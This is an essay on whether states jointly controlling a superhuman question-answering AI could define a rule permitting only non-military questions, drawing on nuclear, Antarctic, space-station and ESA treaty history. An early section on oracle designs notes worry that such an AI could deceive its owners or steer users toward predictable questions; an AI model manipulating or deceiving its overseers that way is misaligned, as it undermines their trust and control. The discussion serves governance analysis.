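# Can a civilian-only rule for questions to a shared superhuman advisor be defined?

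## The shared advisor, the proposed rule and four tests of a definition

Under a civilian-only rule, states that jointly control a powerful AI system may ask it only non-military questions. The system, called the shared advisor, answers questions far better than any human expert and does nothing else. The arrangement is hypothetical. Its appeal is that rivals who would never let one another own such a system might agree to own it together, using it to develop vaccines and improve harvests but not to help their armies. Whether they could keep to that agreement depends on what "non-military" means when someone has to decide whether a particular question is allowed.

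States have already had to define that word in treaties on nuclear energy, outer space and chemical weapons, and in export licences and research contracts. Those attempts are most of the available evidence.

### An AI that only answers

Researchers call an AI of this kind an oracle. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) defined an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They thought it might be safer than an unrestricted AI, though still potentially dangerous. Some oracles are narrow, such as a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but useless for anything else. *Superintelligence 15*, a set of reading-group notes, takes this example from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The shared advisor would be a general oracle that takes questions on any subject.

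Much of the work on oracles comes from worry that the machine itself might have its own goals and deceive its owners. A system that only answers questions seems to leave less room for that. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a detailed design called Scientist AI. They would train a predictor on a fixed body of statements, each labelled as a direct observation or as something that somebody claimed. The predictor then estimates how probable any further statement is. Nothing that happens after people use an answer feeds back into the training, so the training never rewards the predictor for steering events. A separate layer of code releases or withholds each answer depending on how much harm the predictor expects its release to cause. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) is less reassuring about oracles in general, arguing that even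 a system whose only goal is lower prediction error has an incentive to push its users towards questions with predictable answers.

Even if the engineers succeed completely and the advisor is honest, with no aims of its own, the people who question it will still have aims. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse of an honest predictor from their safety argument. According to *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom's chapter warns that people might misuse an oracle that works exactly as intended. A civilian-only rule is meant to address such misuse.

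A machine that cannot act on the world directly could still shift the balance between states, because people ask questions in order to act on the answers. A government that will not let the machine build anything can ask for a blueprint and build the thing itself. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) describes influence on the world as the point of consulting an oracle, not a defect in it.

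The value of an answer depends on who else has it. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, show this with a two-player treasure hunt. The treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and each player picks one to search. If only one player picks the right place, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise, each gets ½. Without advice, both average ½. If an oracle privately tells one player where the treasure is, the rival searches there too half the time and they split it. The other half of the time, the informed player takes everything. The informed player therefore averages ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾, and the rival averages ¼. If the oracle tells both players, each gets ½ again.

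Private access can also hurt the player who has it. In another of their games, where the players' interests partly overlap, one player knows that the other has a private advisor and plays differently because of it. The advised player ends up with 2 instead of the 3 she would have had without the advisor. Rivals may well react to an advisor before anyone uses it.

Giving every answer to every member works in the treasure hunt, but it does less for a member who fears attack. Mattsson and colleagues prove that, in almost all games where one side's gain is the other's loss, public advice that always lets a defender find her best defence also lets an attacker find his best attack. Each side's best plan is a mix of moves, played with certain probabilities, and in a large game neither side may be able to work out its plan unaided. If the advisor publishes the defender's plan, the attacker can work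 out which moves she uses and which of his own moves do best against them. His best mix must leave her equally well off whichever of those moves she plays. So for each move *i* that she uses, Σⱼ Aᵢⱼqⱼ = v, where Aᵢⱼ is what she gets when he answers with move *j*, qⱼ is the probability he gives to that move, and v is the same for every *i*. Together with the condition that his probabilities sum to 1, this gives him a set of linear equations with exactly one solution, which is far easier to find than his best plan would be without the advice.

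The proof assumes that the attacker computes at least as well as the defender and that the advisor cannot tell them apart. Checking users in advance might weaken the second assumption, since the shared advisor's users would be identifiable governments. But knowing which government is asking does not show whether it is attacking or defending, because the same government runs air defences and bombers. Partial advice can sometimes do better. In one further game, the oracle reveals the facts in two situations and stays vague in two others, which raises the defender from ½ to ¾. States also trade with one another, which players in these games mostly cannot, so the theorem does not carry over directly. It is still a good reason not to treat "defensive" as a safe substitute for "civilian".

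### Two proposals for joint control

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed one international facility with a monopoly on advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition but roughly means AI that can do most of the work people do.) Member states would ban training AI models with more than a set amount of computing power anywhere else. The facility would stay off the internet, and its scientists would sign secrecy agreements and could be imprisoned for breaking them. All member countries would share the benefits. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis expect the first benefits to be scientific results, such as medical breakthroughs, which the facility could pass to every member at little or no extra cost.

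Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a newer and more concrete plan. Forethought, a research organisation, published it as work in progress and warned that the specifics are almost certainly off. The plan, called "Intelsat for AGI", borrows from Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and countries essential to the chip industry, such as the Netherlands and Japan. Other countries, including China, could join later. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to carry ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The project's stated aim is to develop advanced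 AI for all humanity "while preventing destructive or destabilising applications of AI technology".

Neither proposal contains a rule on permitted questions. Both are for a broader machine than the shared advisor, one that would eventually do economic work as well as answer questions, so the omission is not very surprising.

The 2023 proposal's nearest equivalent to a civilian-only rule is a check on the facility's outputs. Hausenloy and colleagues want staff to verify that scientific results pose no safety risk before release, and to vet the facility's research before sharing it even with researchers from member countries. They worry, for example, about a technique that would make existing AI models much stronger if it got out. A result could easily pass that check and still help a country's navy.

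Forethought comes closer in a few places. Its draft treaty defines a "safe" model partly as one that cannot help rogue actors with catastrophic plans, such as new biological weapons, but "rogue actors" presumably excludes member governments. Non-members that refrain from training large models would receive a promise that nobody will use the project's AI to violate any country's sovereignty. That limits what members do with the results, but a member could still use the AI to design better submarines without breaking the promise. The plan also cites the chance to ban certain especially dangerous uses outright as an advantage of a monopoly, but it does not list those uses. A companion note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes limiting only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and promoting helpful ones such as forecasting.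 Forecasts are as useful to a general staff as to a health ministry, so that line would not separate military from civilian questions either.

The stated aim may not be enough by itself, because "destabilising" and "military" mean different things. A new export industry can destabilise a neighbour without any military involvement, and some military equipment, such as early-warning radar, can calm a crisis. Someone would also have to interpret the aim. Forethought's list of major decisions includes enforcement of the project's agreements but not rulings on single questions, so by default those rulings would need only a simple majority, which the United States holds. A civilian-only rule added to this plan would need its own article on who decides.

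### The model clause

The wording closest to a civilian-only rule is in the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes nuclear energy and checks that states do not misuse it. Seventy states signed the statute on 26 October 1956. In *Atoms for Peace*, Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), who had both worked for the American negotiator, thought the new body unusual because it combined a positive function with a negative one. Article II sets out both functions. The Agency must spread the benefits of atomic energy throughout the world and ensure, "so far as it is able", that the assistance it provides or controls "is not used in such a way as to further any military purpose".

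The body in charge of a shared advisor would likewise have to give out answers and keep them from armies. Replacing "assistance" with "answers" in Article II of the statute produces a draft of the rule.

The substitution has some basis in the statute itself. Article III, which lists the Agency's functions, repeats the military-purpose formula for safeguards (the accounting, monitoring and inspection by which the Agency checks nuclear material) and explicitly applies it to "information" as well as materials and equipment. The statute also has a procedure for requests. Under Article XI, a member that wants help with a project must explain the project's purpose and extent, and the Agency may send qualified people to examine it before the governing board decides. For the shared advisor, the equivalent would be to require a statement of reasons with each question.

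The verb "further" matters most, because a person can further a purpose without sharing it. An engineer who designs a better battery for delivery vans furthers a military purpose if the army later puts the battery into its drones. On this reading, the clause covers effects as well as intentions, however many steps lie between the help and the army. A lawyer could argue for a narrower reading in which only the conduct of the person using the assistance counts, because "used in such a way" suggests a user who does something in particular with it. But the ordinary sense of "further" favours the wide reading, and "any" widens it so much that even heating for a barracks might be covered. Euratom, the European atomic energy community, and later nuclear agreements did not keep that breadth.

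Two other features of the text weaken it as a prohibition. First, Article II of the official version, the United Nations' *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957), is headed "Objectives", and it places the duty on the Agency, only as far as the Agency is able. Second, Article XX defines enriched uranium down to the ratio of its isotopes but does not define "military purpose".

People who write about AI governance often borrow from the IAEA. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and reports the standard objection to them, which is that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI is a general-purpose technology used throughout the economy. The objection is strong here, because a question can be about anything, whereas enriched uranium has only a handful of uses. Hatz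 replies that an analogy can be useful without being a close match, and that we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That seems right for Article II, which is useful mainly because states have had seventy years to discover its flaws.

### Four things "definable" can mean

People who disagree about whether anyone can define "civilian question" are often judging definitions by different tests. There are at least four, and a wording that does well on one may do badly on another.

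Clear meaning is the least demanding requirement. A wording meets it if there are some questions that any competent reader would call military and others that any competent reader would call civilian, even if other cases are unsettled. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made this point in a 1958 essay, *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, using a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly keeps out cars, and a park keeper can enforce it even though people could argue about whether it also keeps out bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the plain cases the core of a word's meaning and the arguable ones its penumbra, and he thought that every general word in a rule has both.

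"Non-military question" has a core in this sense. How to make a warhead more accurate is a military question, and the date of a medieval manuscript is a civilian one. Those two examples don't show what share of questions would fall in between. Hart's critic Lon Fuller argued in the same year that readers consult a rule's purpose even for cases that look plain. He asked whether a working army truck counts as a vehicle if some citizens want to mount it on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. People can at least recognize a car by sight, but many questions look the same whether a farmer or a general sends them, so a civilian-only rule would probably rely on purpose much more often than the park rule does.

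A definition is applicable if, in practice, trained reviewers working separately reach the same verdict on a question before the advisor answers it. The verdict must come first because nobody can take back an answer, such as a design, once a government has read it, whereas the IAEA can demand the return of uranium.

One could measure applicability by sending the same questions to two panels that do not confer. Raw agreement would overstate how consistently the panels apply the rule, because some of it would be due to chance. If each panel passes nine questions in ten, two panels that decided at random would still agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by 1 minus the chance agreement. Two panels that agree on 85% of questions would score (0.85 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.17, which is poor.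 The few questions that somebody wants to refuse matter most, and reviewers could be close to guessing on those even when their overall agreement is high.

Verifiability means that the other members, who may distrust the state asking a question, can check whether it kept the rule. How hard this is depends on the rule's wording. If only the text of the question matters, a complete log that every member can read would help a great deal. If the asker's purpose matters, the log shows only what the asker chose to write down. If later use matters, rivals would need to track how the answer was used in laboratories and factories. A shared log would also reveal a good deal about a government's plans and weaknesses, since it would list everything that government wants to know.

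Sufficiency is the hardest of the four tests. A rule is sufficient if it prevents military advantage when everyone keeps it, and the members presumably want the rule for this purpose. A state might ask only questions that every reviewer passes, hide nothing, and still end up with a stronger army because it has become richer or its engineers have become more skilled.

Two deliberately bad rules show that a rule can pass some of the tests and badly fail others. A ban on any question that contains the word "missile" has a clear meaning, a clerk could apply it, and a rival could check it from the log. But it would prevent almost nothing, because anyone can ask about rockets instead. A ban on any question whose answer will ever help any army would be sufficient if members could keep it, but no reviewer could apply it, since no reviewer knows what an answer will lead to in twenty years. The practical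 problem is to find a wording between these two that does tolerably well on all four tests, if one exists.

### Eight sample questions

Problems with a wording are easier to see when someone has to apply it, so the eight questions below can serve as a fixed test for any version of the rule. A member government might send questions like these to a shared advisor. The list gives no verdicts. It also leaves out who is asking and why, because wordings differ on whether a reviewer needs to know that.

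1. How can farmers raise wheat yields in dry land?
2. Which turbine alloy would tolerate more heat than the present ones?
3. What is the best opening offer in a negotiation over sharing a river?
4. Which tax reform would raise economic growth the most?
5. What would make an effective vaccine against a new family of viruses?
6. What is the best way to supply 50,000 people after an earthquake?
7. How can engineers make a submarine's pump quieter?
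8. Is this conjecture in number theory true, and what is the proof?

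## "Peaceful" as non-military and as non-aggressive: Antarctica and outer space

A drafter who found "any military purpose" too broad might instead borrow the phrase "peaceful purposes" from the treaties on Antarctica and outer space. States left it undefined in those treaties, and governments have read it in two ways ever since.

On the non-military reading, an activity is peaceful only if it serves no military function. On the non-aggressive reading, it is peaceful unless it involves a threat or use of force that the United Nations Charter forbids. The Charter permits self-defence, so many military activities count as peaceful in this sense. Parsonson, in *Europe in Space*, quotes Sarah Madden, a London space lawyer, who likewise says that the broader reading includes military purposes as long as they are defensive.

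A satellite that photographs foreign airfields for a general staff is not peaceful on the non-military reading, because informing a general staff is a military function. It is peaceful on the non-aggressive reading, because it attacks nobody and international law does not forbid observation from orbit. The second verdict is less stable, because the same unmodified satellite becomes part of an aggression if the general staff later uses its photographs to plan an invasion.

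The choice between these meanings affects which questions the shared advisor could answer. Suppose a navy sends the sample question about a quieter submarine pump. A reviewer who takes "peaceful" to mean non-military would refuse it, while one who takes it to mean non-aggressive would allow it, since every navy describes its submarines as defensive. A rule based on the non-aggressive reading would exclude only help with aggression, which is already unlawful. It would allow defensive advice, and Mattsson and colleagues proved that in most games of pure conflict such advice, once public, also helps the attacker.

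### Antarctica

*The Antarctic Treaty*, which twelve states signed in 1959, explicitly adopts the non-military reading of "peaceful". Article I reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and prohibits "any measures of a military nature", such as bases and fortifications, military manoeuvres, and tests of any type of weapon. The words "such as" make these examples, so the ban also covers military measures that the treaty does not list.

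The article's second paragraph allows military personnel and equipment for research or any other peaceful purpose, so whether an activity is allowed depends on its purpose rather than on who carries it out. An air force crew may fly scientists and fuel to the South Pole, but it may not rehearse a parachute assault there. Under the same wording, the shared advisor would have to answer a naval oceanographer who asks how sea ice forms for a climate study, but refuse the same officer if the aim were to hide submarines under the ice. The reviewer would need some way to find out the officer's purpose.

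The ban has largely held. In more than sixty years, no state has openly fortified a base or tested a weapon in Antarctica. The treaty's examples of banned activities help, because any visitor would recognise a fort, and Article VII keeps every station "open at all times to inspection" (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2020). Article IV removes one motive for sending troops, since nothing a state does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can strengthen its territorial claim.

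The Antarctic rule has probably held mainly because armies never had much to gain there. Governments gave up the right to garrison a continent with no towns, far from any likely front. Antarctica's good record is therefore weak evidence that the same wording would work for something armies badly want.

Recent disputes concern satellite antennas, which armies do want in Antarctica. Satellites in polar orbits pass near the pole on every circuit, so an antenna there can collect their data many times a day. In 2023 analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warned that a new Chinese station on the Ross Sea would be well placed to pick up signals from Australia and New Zealand. China opened the station, called Qinling, in 2024 and rejects the charge. Norwegian critics have complained that antennas at Norway's Troll station handle images that armed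 forces use.

An inspector can confirm that a satellite dish exists and which way it points, but she cannot tell from the dish whether its signal carries a map of sea ice or a picture of a harbour. The sea-ice map would also be useful to a navy, and Article I of the Antarctic Treaty contains no guidance on data that has both civilian and military uses.

### What the space treaty bans, and where

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 borrowed much of the Antarctic Treaty's wording but applied it unevenly. The US State Department's summary, *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, distinguishes two restrictions in Article IV. The first bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit and from celestial bodies. The second limits the use of the Moon and other celestial bodies to peaceful purposes and adds a list of bans similar to the Antarctic Treaty's.

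| Place | Must its use be "peaceful"? | General ban on military measures? | Listed bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctica (Article I) | Yes | Yes | Bases, fortifications, manoeuvres, weapons tests |
| Moon and other celestial bodies | Yes | No | The same, plus military installations and weapons of mass destruction |
| Earth orbit | No | No | Weapons of mass destruction |

Article IV does not require states to use orbit peacefully, and the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, a 1978 legal study, makes the same point. The article also does not bar conventional weapons from orbit, or missiles that cross space without entering orbit. The text in NTI's *Outer Space Treaty* forbids military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on the Moon, but the drafters left out the Antarctic Treaty's general phrase, "measures of a military nature", which would have covered activities not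 on that list. Lawyers can therefore argue about whether an unlisted military activity is allowed on the Moon, while a state can carry one out in orbit, subject to the UN Charter.

The gap suited both superpowers, although they defended different readings. In January 1958, three months after the first Sputnik, President Eisenhower proposed to the Soviet premier that states use space only for peaceful purposes. He was thinking of missiles, and his government was already working on spy satellites. In 1962 Senator Albert Gore stated the American position explicitly, telling the United Nations that the test of a space activity was whether it was consistent with the Charter, not whether it was military.

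The Soviet Union held that "peaceful" meant non-military. Its draft declaration of the same year would have condemned the use of satellites to gather intelligence over foreign territory. But the Soviet Union had begun flying its own spy satellites, under a name that suggested science, and in 1963 its diplomats dropped the objection. In the arms control agreements of 1972, each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means" of verification, mainly its spy satellites.

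States came to read "peaceful" as "non-aggressive" in orbit because both sides wanted the satellites, and each gained something from the other having them. American policy has since made this reading explicit. SpaceNews' *National Space Policy* reproduces the principle that peaceful purposes "allow for activities in pursuit of national security goals". Later talks on anti-satellite weapons failed, and the list of things banned from orbit has not grown.

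### The space station and the question of who decides

Those satellites each belonged to a single state. The International Space Station is a closer parallel to the shared advisor because the several governments that paid for it had to accommodate rival ideas of "peaceful" in one facility.

In January 1984 President Reagan told NASA, the American civilian space agency, to build a space station and invited allies to join. Canada, Japan and members of the European Space Agency (ESA) accepted. The American military seemed uninterested. Petras's *Military use of the International Space Station* describes a 1983 Defense Department study that found no task that only a crewed station could perform.

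*Military Use of the International Space Station*, Spradling's thesis from about 1989, gives the fullest account of what happened next. In March 1984 NASA's head wrote that the station would be open to any paying customer, including the Defense Department, "for peaceful purposes". Each partner interpreted that phrase in the way that suited it, and hardly anyone raised the matter for more than two years.

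In November 1986 the talks stalled because the partners wanted to run the station by consensus and NASA wanted to keep a veto. When other American departments reviewed the drafts, the Defense Department saw that foreign governments might gain a say over its work on board. In December it announced that it wanted to use the station after all. Spradling thinks the main motive was research for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme that critics called Star Wars. In Smithsonian Magazine's *How Cold War Politics Shaped International Space Station*, the historian John Logsdon says he thinks the department wanted a station with no foreigners in it and tried to make the talks fail.

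A new American draft in February 1987 let the United States use its share of the station for national security. A partner could object to such work inside its own module but not inside an American one. The United States could block what a partner did even in the partner's own module.

The partners were not very strict about "peaceful". Even Japan, the most sensitive of them, had indicated that small military activities might be acceptable. ESA wanted a management body with equal votes to decide whether each doubtful use was peaceful. The partners, who were planning to contribute about $3.8 billion, disagreed with Washington over who would make that decision. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger would not give it up. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987), he wrote to the secretary of state that the country must be ready "to go forward alone if the price of cooperation is too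 high".

The compromise left "peaceful" undefined. Instead, Article 9.8(b) of the 1988 text lets the partner that provides an element, such as a laboratory module, determine whether a proposed use of that element is peaceful. Negotiators moved the explicit mention of national security into separate letters, in which the United States stated its right to national security uses and each partner confirmed it. NASA kept the right to make the final decision when the partners could not agree. Because Canada's contribution was part of the station's common infrastructure, Canada could not stop its military use, so it obtained a promise that NASA would buy Canada out if a dispute could not be resolved.

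The clause survived when Russia joined. It is Article 9.3(b) of the 1998 agreement, which the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) reproduces. As an exception, no partner may invoke the clause to stop another from using resources that come from the station's infrastructure. Japan can therefore keep a military experiment out of the Japanese laboratory, but Canada cannot deny use of the robotic arm to a military experiment in the American laboratory. Article 1 calls the station "civil", but the article on definitions defines neither "civil" nor "peaceful".

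This works well for getting a verdict before anything happens, because one named government has to give it. Checking is harder. Petras cites the point that outsiders without access to a mission's flight data cannot know how much military information its crew gathered. Petras also found that the partners still disagreed about what "peaceful" means aboard the station.

The clause would be hard to copy for the shared advisor. Each module of a station has an owner, but the advisor is one machine that answers everybody, so it resembles the station's infrastructure, which the clause exempts. The members could divide the advisor artificially by giving each government a quota of questions and letting each government judge its own questions, but that would leave no joint rule.

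### The European Space Agency changes course

Article II of ESA's founding convention uses the strongest form of the phrase, committing the agency to cooperation "for exclusively peaceful purposes". According to Breaking Defense's *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new ‘non-aggressive’ space security initiative* (2025), ESA presented itself as purely civil for its first 50 years and disavowed any connection to defence. Fear of Russia and doubts about American help led it to change this position.

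In November 2025, ministers meeting in Bremen approved €22.3 billion in contributions to the European Space Agency (ESA), the largest in its history. By Breaking Defense's count, about €1.35 billion of this went to a programme called European Resilience from Space, which begins with frequent, very detailed satellite images. ESA (2025) announced a clear mandate for "non-aggressive defence purposes" and called it a historic change. A month earlier, Posaner (2025), in *European Space Agency launches into defence with military satellite plan*, had reported that ESA wanted roughly €1 billion for a military-grade reconnaissance network that would send images less than 30 minutes apart. ESA, whose purposes are exclusively peaceful, is now pursuing satellites that count as peaceful only if the word means non-aggressive rather than non-military.

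ESA later set up a directorate whose work follows its members' security and defence priorities, and appointed the directorate's head in January 2026. By June, European officials had approved performance requirements for a future Earth observation system for security, Aviation Week's *European Earth Observation Requirements Sign-Off Could Spur Extra Cash* reported.

Nobody amended the convention. Josef Aschbacher, ESA's director general, told Posaner that an amendment was unnecessary because the members had discussed the wording at length and took it to cover defence. In his view, the best proof that they accepted this was their request that he propose a programme. ESA told Parsonson that it and its members have "consistently" understood the phrase to prohibit only aggressive activities that threaten or breach the peace.

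"Consistently" and "historic change" can both be true, despite the tension between them, if the broad reading was available for a long time and ESA made little use of it. This fits Madden's account that the agency stayed out of defence in its early years but has read the phrase broadly for at least 20 years. Aschbacher's argument is also legally respectable, since the parties to a treaty can settle its meaning by how they apply it. But this means the words bind ESA only as long as its members want them to. The word "exclusively" made no difference, although it looks like a safeguard. The convention of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, explicitly rules out military work, which leaves less room for reinterpretation.

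Governments have begun to fund work that fits the new reading. Parsonson reports that they pledged €166.63 million to the programme's observation element, more than the €100 million requested. Human and robotic exploration received just over €2.9 billion of the €3.7 billion requested. One budget round is not enough to show that defence took the money from exploration. Still, if the shared advisor could answer only a limited number of questions a day, a broad reading of "peaceful" might let defence questions crowd out the vaccine questions, even if no one forbade them.

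### The word and the list

One could conclude from this history that "peaceful purposes" survives only because each party gives the term its own meaning. Nina Klimburg-Witjes, of the University of Vienna, thinks the convention's vagueness is what allows ESA to support its members' military activities. The station negotiators could have defined the term, but they dealt with the difficulty in side letters instead. If either side had insisted on a definition in 1987, there might well have been no joint station.

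The phrase still had some force. The partners had presented the station to their own publics as a civilian project, and the Pentagon's announcement caused them political trouble. But such vagueness lasts only while the parties can avoid settling what the phrase means. Signatories can go decades without asking one another what "peaceful" means, whereas a reviewer at the shared advisor would face a disputed question within days and have to pass or refuse it. Each verdict would expose the disagreement that the vague wording was meant to hide.

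Defenders of these treaties can reply that the specific bans are what restrain states, and their best evidence comes from orbit. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bans stationing nuclear weapons there, and no state is known to have done so. Armed forces have, however, filled orbit with satellites for reconnaissance, communications and targeting, which the article does not mention. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear device, which Russia denied. The legal complaint was simpler to state than any a government could have made about a spy satellite.

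That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a warhead in orbit is expensive, awkward to control and mostly inferior to a missile on the ground. States may have listed only what they were willing to do without. I think the reply is right about where the restraint lies, but it does not show that a list could keep anyone from doing something they valued.

A list also needs items that people can recognise. An inspector can recognise a fort, and a reviewer would recognise a request for a warhead design. A request for a quieter pump is harder to classify, because the same pump would suit both a military submarine and a research vessel that listens for whales.

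## From "any military purpose" to "no nuclear explosives": submarines and defence exemptions

In the 1960s governments had to decide whether a submarine's reactor was a forbidden use of nuclear energy. The IAEA's 1956 statute forbids using the Agency's help for such a reactor, because a warship furthers a military purpose. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, permits submarine reactors because it bans nuclear explosives but not other military uses of nuclear energy.

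### Why the treaty permits an engine

The NPT recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. Every other member promises not to make or acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices" and accepts safeguards. According to the treaty text on the website Hiroshima for Peace, the exclusive purpose of these safeguards is to prevent diversion from peaceful uses to such weapons and devices. An engine is neither a nuclear weapon nor a nuclear explosive device. Mayhew (2023), in *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards*, concludes that the treaty allows non-explosive military uses, regardless of how enriched the uranium is or whether the state made or imported it.

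The duty on suppliers has the same gap. A paper for the NPT Review Conference (2000) quotes Article III.2, under which no member may supply nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state "for peaceful purposes" unless safeguards apply to the material. The article does not require safeguards on material that a supplier openly sends for a warship.

The negotiators knew about this. According to *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (Rauf, 2025), Italy and Germany were the states that took up the limit to "peaceful nuclear activities" in 1967 and 1968, and then helped write the exemption for military uses into the standard safeguards agreement. Italy was planning a nuclear-powered naval supply ship at the time.

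The broad ban did not lapse, however. Article III.A.5 of the statute, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) quotes, lets the Agency apply safeguards to the things it supplies or supervises, and also wherever states ask for them. The words "any military purpose" appear only in the first power, and NPT safeguards rest on the second, as Mayhew points out. The IAEA model agreement for NPT members preserves the older promise that a state will not use Agency help with a project to further any military purpose. So a government may put its own uranium into a submarine, but not a fuel it developed in an Agency project.

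The shared advisor's answers are more like the Agency's help than like a state's own uranium, because a common body gives them out and can refuse to. That is a fair argument for keeping the broad wording, though the Agency has found it hard to apply to its own help. Under rules from the late 1970s, governments that receive technical assistance promise not to use it for any military purpose, but the Agency applies safeguards only to assistance in a few "sensitive technological areas", such as enriching uranium. Its board conceded that precise thresholds were difficult to draw in some fields and left officials to judge case by case, based on factors such as the nature and scope of the information. Information available in journals needed no safeguards.

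### India's peaceful explosion

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States agreed to sell India the heavy water to run it. India promised Canada that it would use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes. It promised the United States that the heavy water would be for researching and using atomic energy for peaceful purposes. Neither agreement defined "peaceful" or mentioned explosions.

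On 18 May 1974 Indian scientists exploded a device under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from that reactor. The Indian government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion, part of a study of uses such as mining and earth-moving.

There was some basis for saying this in 1974. American engineers had set off more than two dozen nuclear explosions to test whether the blasts could dig harbours or release natural gas, and Soviet engineers were still doing similar work. Article V of the NPT, which India had not joined, promises members the benefits of peaceful explosions. The IAEA had written guidelines for observing "nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes".

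Canada held that a peaceful explosion and a bomb test are the same thing. Pierre Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, had warned Indira Gandhi in 1971 that using Canadian-supplied material for an explosive device would make Canada reconsider its nuclear cooperation. She replied that there was no need to interpret the agreements for a hypothetical case. Canada suspended its help within days of the test and ended it for good in 1976.

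The American position was less consistent. In a 1970 note, the United States had told India that it would consider such explosives incompatible with the two countries' agreements. After the test, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger stressed that the plutonium came from a Canadian reactor. American officials at first denied that US heavy water had played any part, but conceded in 1976 that it very probably had.

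All three governments knew what had exploded and where the plutonium came from. India judged the explosion by its stated aim, while Canada judged it by what the device was. The United States agreed with Canada on paper and then avoided finding a breach. An inspector could not have settled the disagreement, because the same device can be used to dig a canal or destroy a city. Raja Ramanna, who had led the Indian team, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

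Exporters addressed this by no longer asking about a buyer's aims. From December 1974, Canada required its customers to renounce all nuclear explosives, whatever the stated purpose. The main exporting countries, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, followed with common guidelines, which the IAEA published in 1978. Under these guidelines, a buyer's government must give a formal assurance that explicitly excludes any use that would result in a nuclear explosive device.

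Banning nuclear explosives even for civilian use worked partly because so little was lost. Nuclear excavation left radioactive craters and nuclear gas wells produced radioactive gas, so hardly anybody missed them. Much more would be lost by banning most of the subjects people might ask a shared advisor about. Refusing every question about heat-resistant turbine alloys, for example, would keep the answers out of airliners and power stations as well as fighter engines.

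American legislators kept a broader restriction on their own country's exports. Since 1978 they have required most new nuclear trade agreements to prohibit use for explosives or "any other military purpose". Negotiators then had to specify which uses did not count as military. The 2009 agreement with the United Arab Emirates exempts electricity that a military base draws from an ordinary power network and isotopes used to treat patients in a military setting. Because nuclear material has so few uses, this short list largely resolves the worry that the statute might forbid even heating a barracks.

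### How paragraph 14 works

A non-nuclear-weapon state that wants a nuclear submarine has to take uranium out of safeguards, because inspectors cannot follow it to sea. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement (document INFCIRC/153) contains the procedure:

1. The state tells the Agency what the activity is. It must make clear that the use breaks no earlier promise to keep this material in peaceful use, and that the material will not go into nuclear explosives while safeguards are off.
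2. The state and the Agency make an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
3. Safeguards stop, but only while the material is in the military activity.
4. The state keeps the Agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material in the country, and of any exports.
5. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity, for example when a navy hands spent fuel to a civilian store.

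The first step can be an obstacle. South Korea's trade agreement with the United States excludes military use, so South Korea could not simply take fuel it had imported under the agreement for power stations and use it in a submarine.

The Agency's role is deliberately small. It must agree promptly, and its agreement covers only matters such as timing and reporting. The agreement may not involve approving the military activity or learning its secrets. Mayhew traces these limits to the committee that drafted the text around 1970. The Agency's director general had proposed that its Board of Governors, a body of member states, approve each arrangement. Delegates objected that the NPT allowed such uses, so no government should be able to block a use it disliked.

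The drafters called these uses "non-peaceful activities" in the heading and "non-proscribed military activity" in the text. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024), writing about how states should approach safeguards, take "peaceful" to mean "non-explosive". A submarine reactor is therefore peaceful by their definition but not by the drafters' heading. The disagreement has little practical effect because the ban does not depend on the word "peaceful". Governments in the space station talks could not avoid the dispute in this way.

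Paragraph 14 is much less clear about when the military activity begins. It might begin when an enrichment plant starts enriching uranium for the navy, when a factory shapes the fuel, or only when the reactor goes into the hull. Years of inspections could depend on the choice. No state had made a paragraph 14 arrangement when Mayhew wrote in 2023.

### Australia, Brazil and South Korea

Three non-nuclear-weapon states now want these submarines, and by November 2026 none of them had announced a finished arrangement.

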